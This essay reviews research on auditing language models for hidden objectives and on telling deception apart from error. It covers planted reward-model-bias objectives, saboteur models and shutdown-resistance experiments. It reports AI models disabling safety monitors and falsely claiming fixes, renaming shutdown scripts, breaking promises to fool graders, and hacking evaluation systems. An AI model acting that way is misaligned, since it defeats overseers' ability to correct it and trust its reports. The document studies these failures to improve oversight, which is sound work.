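The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford University study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the chatbot to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

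An investigator might notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes, writes whole numbers with decimal places and ends its answers by recommending films. The game rewards unification, because to win she has to find the common cause of these habits rather than explain each one separately. The common cause is that the model does whatever it believes reward models score highly. An investigator who reports a taste for chocolate and a taste for films makes the same kind of mistake as the models that gave several narrow hypotheses about dalpists.

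There is some evidence that the common cause is real and not just the researchers' description of 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way but left five biases out of the later training. The model started to act more on those five too, which separate habits wouldn't explain.

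Four teams of people played the original game, and three of them found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. Searching the data is a legitimate way to investigate, but a document that describes the flaw in plain words makes it much easier to find, and such documents rarely exist for real flaws.

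Other kinds of evidence were less dependable. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a passage about an assistant behaving strangely, and 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed something about reward models. In the replication, the rate fell almost to zero after the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. They found an internal feature that was active both when the model showed its habits and when it read about the Oxford study. But the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, so an investigator who didn't know the answer could have interpreted it in several ways. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

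### Pooling many investigations

A model can play the same auditing game repeatedly because it can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the Marks game to an agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, like the models that kept naming the same hackers. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

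If each investigation succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n investigations succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.13, four investigations would reach 43 per cent if somebody recognised the right answer whenever one of them found it. Anthropic ran "many", so 42 per cent is probably well short of what perfect pooling would achieve. Either the agents made some of the same mistakes, or the process that combined their findings sometimes chose the wrong one. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both the 13 and the 42 per cent.

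Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for people to read.

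In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it was fixed. An automated auditor called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

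Petri's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when Petri combined the summaries, because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways. For example, if ten of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, which looks like noise. Yet one of the saboteurs had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A saboteur is far more likely to write that than a harmless model is, so a single instance should have outweighed hundreds of unremarkable conversations. The researcher won by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

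Unlike most auditing games, this one also included models with nothing planted in them. Such models are needed to measure how often an auditor makes false accusations. If 50 out of 1,000 models had a hidden aim, an auditor that caught 60 per cent of them but also accused 10 per cent of the others would accuse 30 guilty models and 95 innocent ones. Only 24 per cent of its accusations would be right. Treutlein and colleagues had only two harmless models, too few to estimate the rate of false accusations. Both raised some suspicion, and one of them, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report.

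### When a useful tool doesn't help

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of auditing games. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

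The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can only converse with the target. | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues raw text from many openings that a helper model writes. | 58.0 |
| User messages, with a helper | The target writes what a user might say next. | 53.2 |
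| Prefilling, with a helper | The target has to continue an answer that the helper has begun. | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a helper | The agent has to write the openings itself. | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri's conversations | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations that Petri held with the target. | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | The researchers push the target's internal activity towards honesty. | 22.3 |

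The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it chooses between hypotheses. An agent could list flattery, self-promotion and eight other common faults every time and succeed in some runs without investigating. That strategy would be a useful baseline, for the same reason that ART needs an answer-only test. Every target also had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it, so AuditBench tests attribution but not detection.

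Some tools produced good evidence but still didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as before, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It got better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 out of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37 out of 64, down from 60). Honesty steering made targets claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

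The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One kind of model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable features, found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. In another game, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent diagnosed sycophancy, which explains the enthusiasm but not why it grew. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one is hard. This fits the medical results, where models often recognised diagnoses that they hadn't proposed.

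When the agent succeeded, it used the tool's output as a lead and then ran its own test. Models that favoured Anthropic's staff seemed normal to everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposed them. But when such a target had to write users' messages, it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The training text might simply have mentioned the company often, so the agent compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. Only the favouritism hypothesis predicted a difference. The agent identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

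### Turning internal activity into text

A sparse autoencoder gives the investigator a list of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained a model to describe another model's activity in ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts. One receives the list of numbers that records the target's activity at one point in a text, h, and writes a description, z. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, giving ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small. The researchers measure success by

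variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this procedure directly rewards true descriptions, and many of the details are false. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 also provides causal evidence that descriptions capture something real. The model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted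 the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool on a fault that nobody had planted, which makes it a good case to follow in detail.

1. The odd observation was that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. It answered one message, which mentioned vodka, in Russian.

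2. The word "vodka" might have triggered the Russian. But the descriptions of the model's activity referred to Russian before that word appeared, which suggested that the model had already taken the user for a Russian speaker writing in English.

3. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". If the word had been the trigger, the model should have answered in English. It still answered in Russian.

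4. They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the answer began, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

5. They proposed a cause. Someone might have translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues.

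6. They searched the training data and found examples of exactly this kind.

This is a good inference to the best explanation. The champagne test separated two rival hypotheses that both fitted the original message. The final hypothesis covers all five languages, includes a mechanism and led the researchers to a fact they hadn't known. The inference is weaker as proof that the examples caused the fault, because a large training set contains many kinds of error and a search for one kind may well succeed. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test. The result is also only a partial success for automated auditing, because a model wrote the descriptions but people thought of the faulty translations.

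### How far can auditors trust internal tools?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their tool to an automated auditor playing the Marks game. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original paper, which avoids one form of contamination. With the tool, the auditor could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical win, the auditor got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of that model's activity, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models.

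The tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit to the common cause, which is the harder part of the game. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help, because they picked out individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of a reward model's bias.

Access to more data sometimes made the auditor perform worse. The invented Oxford study was in the documents from the first stage of training, and an auditor that could search only those documents often found it almost at once. An auditor that could also search data from later stages mostly looked there, because it assumed that misbehaviour starts late in training. Mistaken geophysics similarly misled Dellsén's geologists when they judged continental drift.

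The result probably makes the tool look somewhat better than it is. The researchers read the activity at a layer where earlier work on this model had already located the idea of reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the common cause. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. That change makes the results hard to compare with Anthropic's 2025 success rates.

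Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and already supports monitors that the company runs in production, but that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 18 months, including finding the root causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

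The need for such tools is also growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read only what a model writes may miss more. An unreliable description can still help if the auditor treats it as a suggestion and tests it, as the researchers did with the champagne. But bad suggestions can mislead, as they did the agents that chased false confessions in AuditBench, and a weak investigator may be better off without them.

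### Are planted flaws a fair test?

The main objection to auditing games is that planted flaws may not resemble accidental ones and could be easier to find. Researchers usually plant them with brief, narrow training, which earlier work found leaves readable traces in a small part of the model. AuditBench strengthens this objection. With a helper, text completion exposed up to 87 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, possibly because the models were partly reciting those documents. When models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

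Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may have a similar advantage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after training, and reports that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours. But if a flaw developed gradually, alongside everything else the model learned, there might be no clean earlier version to compare with.

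Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. One AuditBench behaviour is growing increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, which an investigator would be unlikely to check for. Researchers also train most of these models to resist questioning, whereas nobody had trained Opus 4.6 to hide its switches into Russian.

Defenders of the method reply that without a planted flaw nobody would know the right answer, so nobody could measure how often auditors find it. Sheshadri and colleagues address the doubt by varying the training method and testing each tool on every kind of model. The 2025 replication adds that exploiting reward models is a real problem in current systems, so at least that flaw is realistic. The automated auditors have also found unplanted behaviour. For example, Anthropic's 2025 agent found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state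 in Claude 4.

I think these replies justify using the games but not relying on the percentages. Even the ranking of tools changed with the way a model was trained, so we can infer almost nothing from a success rate of 58 per cent about the chance of finding a natural flaw. The auditors' failures are more likely to carry over to natural flaws. Ignoring a tool, following a false lead and losing the decisive transcript in an average are faults of the investigator, so they would hurt an audit whatever was wrong with the target.

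An audit's setting can also be unrealistic, even when the model's flaw is natural. A model that recognises an audit might behave well until it ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of conversations on 10 out of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned this suspicion in writing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its scenarios from. The transcripts' average score for how well they pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The tested models did not cheat significantly more or less often, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of cheating.

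Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat their game with saboteurs that recognise tests, hide their aims and do their work slightly badly instead of deleting files. That game would be much harder to win, because harmless models often write slightly bad code too, whereas they almost never disable a safety monitor and claim to have fixed it.

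## Can behaviour show that a model is deceiving and not mistaken?

Suppose the agent that had to email 200 customers reports that it emailed all of them, although its records show only 140 attempts. The report is false, and the agent had the information to get it right, but it may not be a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The overseer therefore has to infer what the agent believed and wanted, using only its behaviour and perhaps a reasoning trace, which may leave out what produced the report.

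### Five explanations for one false report

Several explanations predict exactly the same sentence from the agent, so the overseer has to change the conditions and see what it reports then:

| Explanation | Change to the conditions | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intends to mislead her. | Let it know that she can see how many emails went out. | It drops the claim, because she wouldn't believe it. |
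| It made an error, such as losing count. | Give it the correct count just before it reports. | It reports 140. |
| The instructions were ambiguous, and it took "all" to exclude customers in a grace period. | Tell it that "all" means all 200. | It sends the other 60 emails, or reports that it hasn't. |
| It is playing a role, because the prompt reads like a story about a devious employee. | Remove the story. | The false claim disappears. |
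| Training rewarded reports of finished work, so it writes them by habit. | Give it unrelated jobs, some with a reader it could fool and some without. | It makes false claims about equally often in both. |

If the overseer tells the agent that she can see the count, a deceptive agent may correct its report to avoid being caught, but a mistaken one may also correct it after checking its figures. To separate the two explanations, she can give the agent the correct count in every version of the test and change only whether it knows that she has the count too. If it claims 200 when it thinks only it knows the number, and 140 when it knows that she does too, losing count can't explain the difference.

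Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the dog than the poker player.

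The difference matters because developers can usually measure and train away a habit of false reporting, but a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever they test it.

### How much does one suspicious act prove?

Bayes' rule shows how far such tests should move an overseer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is deceiving in 1 per cent of cases. It does something suspicious 80 per cent of the time when it is deceiving and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The overseer then clarifies the instructions and runs the job again. The act persists 70 per cent of the time under deception and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. In 10,000 cases, one would expect these numbers:

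| | Deceiving | Not deceiving | Probability of deception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 1 |
| Suspicious act | 80 | 990 | 7.5 |
| Act persists after clarification | 56 | 49.5 | 53 |

The suspicious act is eight times as likely under deception, but an innocent explanation is still about 12 times as probable as deception because innocent cases were much more common to begin with. The second observation, that the act persisted, is more useful because it is 14 times as likely under deception. If the act had been equally likely to persist under either explanation, the probability of deception would have stayed at 7.5 per cent, however alarming the second act looked. If the act had stopped, that probability would have fallen to 2.5 per cent.

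Nobody knows the base rate of deception, and the probability that a model is deceiving depends heavily on it. After the same two observations, that probability is 10 per cent if the prior is 0.1 per cent, and 93 per cent if the prior is 10 per cent. Two careful people with different priors could therefore agree about every test and still disagree about whether to shut the agent down.

The 5 per cent figure also relies on an unstated assumption about the rival explanations. Clear instructions remove ambiguity, but they may not change a habit. Suppose that half of the innocent acts come from a habit that persists 70 per cent of the time, and that the other half always stop. The act would then persist in 35 per cent of innocent cases, and the probability of deception would be only 14 per cent. Repeating the clarified job 20 times wouldn't help much, because the habit would keep producing the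 act. The overseer would need a different test that separates deception from habit.

### The models that resisted shutdown

A 2025 dispute shows how such a test works on real models. According to BlueDot Impact, which supported a small attempt to replicate the experiment, Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did.

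In the DeepMind version, a model worked through a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. At the third problem, it learned that running the command again would shut it down. Obeying would stop it from submitting its answers, which was also part of its instructions. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| What the model knew | Complied at once (%) |
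|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7 |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84 |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100 |
| The same, and shutdown would lead to its being wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown came after it had submitted its answers | 100 |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged its shutdown 93 per cent of the time. In the more serious failures, it tried to rename the shutdown script or stop it from running, even after the advance warning.

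A strong survival drive should make the model resist more when it expects to be wiped, and sometimes resist even after the maths is finished, but neither happened. Ambiguity in the instructions predicts the whole pattern. It also fits the model's reasoning after the shutdown message, which was about finishing the task or saving its progress whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. A model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases would have only about a 5 per cent chance of complying in all of 1,000 runs, so any remaining resistance in Gemini under these conditions is probably rare.

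This is a good inference to the best explanation, but it has limits. The DeepMind researchers accept that a model could mildly prefer to stay on and still obey a clear order. Their wording also worked better than Palisade's own clarifications, which didn't eliminate resistance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that clearer and stronger instructions changed the models' behaviour. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, and ambiguity alone doesn't explain that.

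Some of the models also gave false accounts of what had happened. Palisade Research writes that they would "lie or hallucinate". One claimed that it had followed the developer's instructions to override shutdown, when the instructions said the opposite. Others copied out the order correctly and then reported that they had disobeyed it. A model that openly admits the act probably isn't trying to hide it, but a false claim about its orders could be an excuse or a mistake. Asking a fresh copy of the model to read the same record and state the orders would help tell which. If it nearly always gets them right, misreading is a less likely explanation.

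### Serving the developer or pleasing the grader

The habit explanation covers two different things. A model may have learned a fixed response that training happened to reward, or it may work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward in each new situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that serves its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

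The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished deception from mistakes by changing what models believed. Teaching a model only about the grader's preferences wasn't enough, because a model that adopts a code style the grader rewards may have inferred that users like it too. Similarly, in a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read invented documents in which EU law favoured one style, and concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law.

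So Højmark and colleagues taught each model two opposing preferences. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both then faced the same test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then has a coding task that it can complete by breaking the promise. The researchers used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training:

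| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

For their tests of coding style, they measured such differences in log-odds, which keeps rates near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with rates in the middle:

gap = log[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

On this measure, the gap in promise-breaking is 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. This means that believing the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68.

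A fixed response or a misunderstanding of the promise would produce similar rates in both columns, because the test was the same in both. The late version's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader only ran tests, and described its plan as deception. The researchers picked that transcript because it was striking, so the rates are better evidence. They also found a similar pattern when the models could falsify a report to regulators.

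The rates don't show how much the supervisor's beliefs mattered to the model, because the researchers varied only what the model believed about the grader and the leadership. They could also tell the model that the supervisor sees every use of the tool. If it then stopped making promises it meant to break, it would resemble the poker player more than the dog.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though on three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. It also worked on a model that another group had trained to cheat at coding. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These checks are reassuring, but the o3 result comes from a single training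 run and mostly short tasks. If the method found no gap in another model, that might mean only that the documents hadn't changed the model's beliefs.

### Why reliable examples of deception are scarce

Some researchers hope to build deception detectors, tools that would use a model's internal activity or its replies to further questions to flag deceptive answers. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough such examples.

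One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has covered up an incident and must answer the President's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, and telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Gemini therefore seems to have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, which is different from lying itself.

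In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, which suggests that the prompt had changed its beliefs. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, and a tester who labelled every contradiction of Gemini's usual answer as a lie would have mislabelled this answer.

Gemma 3 was told to answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with a single letter. The user said that the correct answer would help to build a biological weapon. Gemma gave the wrong letter and then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A competent deceiver wouldn't announce that, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give one letter. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user but unable to leave out the explanation.

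Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this problem. Researchers could label as deceptive only the cases in which a model writes down its intention, but a detector tested on those cases might miss silent deception. They could train a model to deceive, much as auditing games plant hidden flaws, but the model might learn only a reflex, and researchers would still have to check what it believed. They could look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose, but this also requires knowing what the model believes. Incidents from real use would give them more actions to interpret, but those actions would have more possible causes.

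If we know what an animal wants, we can often infer what it believes from what it does, and hunger and fear are usually good guesses about its motives. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the aims. Its behaviour underdetermines them, because different combinations can explain the same answer.

I find this argument persuasive about single answers but less so about general tendencies. Højmark and colleagues compared rates of broken promises under two sets of beliefs, so they didn't have to decide whether any particular broken promise was a lie. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend this sort of comparison. Behaviour can therefore show that a model tends to deceive under certain conditions, even when nobody can tell whether each case is a lie. The comparison assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs, however, and Højmark and colleagues found that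 in some settings models often failed to recall the new facts.

### Two incidents and their motives

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many also wanted to alter the records of their own work. Where METR saw them give a reason for this, it was always to fool the scorer and never people.

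This is fairly strong evidence of an intention to mislead, although the intended target was a program. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, so they may not have expected the scorer to read it. That makes the motives they stated there more believable. They were also mistaken, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so the same act can involve both deception and error.

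METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Without that information, an overseer can't tell whether the agents would deceive a person who was preventing them from getting a good score. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

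The motive is less clear in two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitor to match a reference version and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

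OpenAI thinks the agents' behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is still working out whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation yet. That seems right, because both hypotheses predict what the agents did.

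The two explanations make different predictions about other parts of a program. An agent that copies a reference version too literally should remove a billing tool or a spelling checker as often as a monitor. If it removes ordinary parts in 20 per cent of trials and monitors equally often, copying is enough to explain the behaviour, but if it removes monitors in 60 per cent, something about monitors must matter. The false denial needs a separate test because the agent may have lost track of a change. OpenAI could show the agent the list of changes and vary whether it thinks the user has the list too.

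### Could a model make the diagnosis?

There seems to be no direct test of this yet. Such a test would give a model an apparently deceptive act, ask it to weigh intent against error, ambiguity, role-play and habit, and score its answer. The closest evidence is discouraging, because METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes them as often unreliable.

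In one case, an agent described a malicious change to someone else's code in innocent-looking terms. The model that analysed the record didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change. METR saw no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately played down the incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in it, and METR had to consider whether its own analysts were misleading it or mistaken.

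Researchers could build a partial test without solving the label problem. They can cause a model to make honest false reports, for example by corrupting a tool's output, leaving an instruction ambiguous or adding a fictional frame. Another model would then have to name the known cause of each report and choose one further experiment. The researchers could score the experiment by how differently the rival explanations predict its result, so just asking the first model whether it had lied would score badly. This would show how often the tested model mistakes an innocent error for deception, but not how often it misses real deception, which would require examples that everyone accepts as real.

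### When a model suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that a model responds to the change the tester made. If it detects that it is being tested, it may respond to that instead. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and choosing the user's side. They taught preferences through training documents partly because a preference stated in the prompt can reveal the test.

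The earlier calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a deceiving model recognises the clarified job as a test nine times out of ten and then behaves well. The chance that the suspicious act persists under deception falls from 70 to 7 per cent, close to the 5 per cent for innocent cases. If the act persists, the probability of deception is only 10 per cent instead of 53. If it stops, the probability is 7.3 per cent, hardly lower than the 7.5 per cent before the test.

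A model's suspicion about its task can also make it look deceptive when it is not. In the shutdown experiment, 33 per cent of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among those with an advance warning, the figure was 89 per cent. A model that treats its task as a trick puzzle may sabotage a script that it would leave alone in ordinary work.

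In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) tracks one version of the problem, which it calls "oversight gaming". In these cases, a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and then acts in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI identifies them from written reasoning, so it misses cases in which a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

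The October cases avoid some of this difficulty because they happened in real coding jobs, but nobody controlled the conditions. OpenAI could replay the same jobs with the original files and instructions, and change only whether the part missing from the reference version was a monitor or a billing tool.
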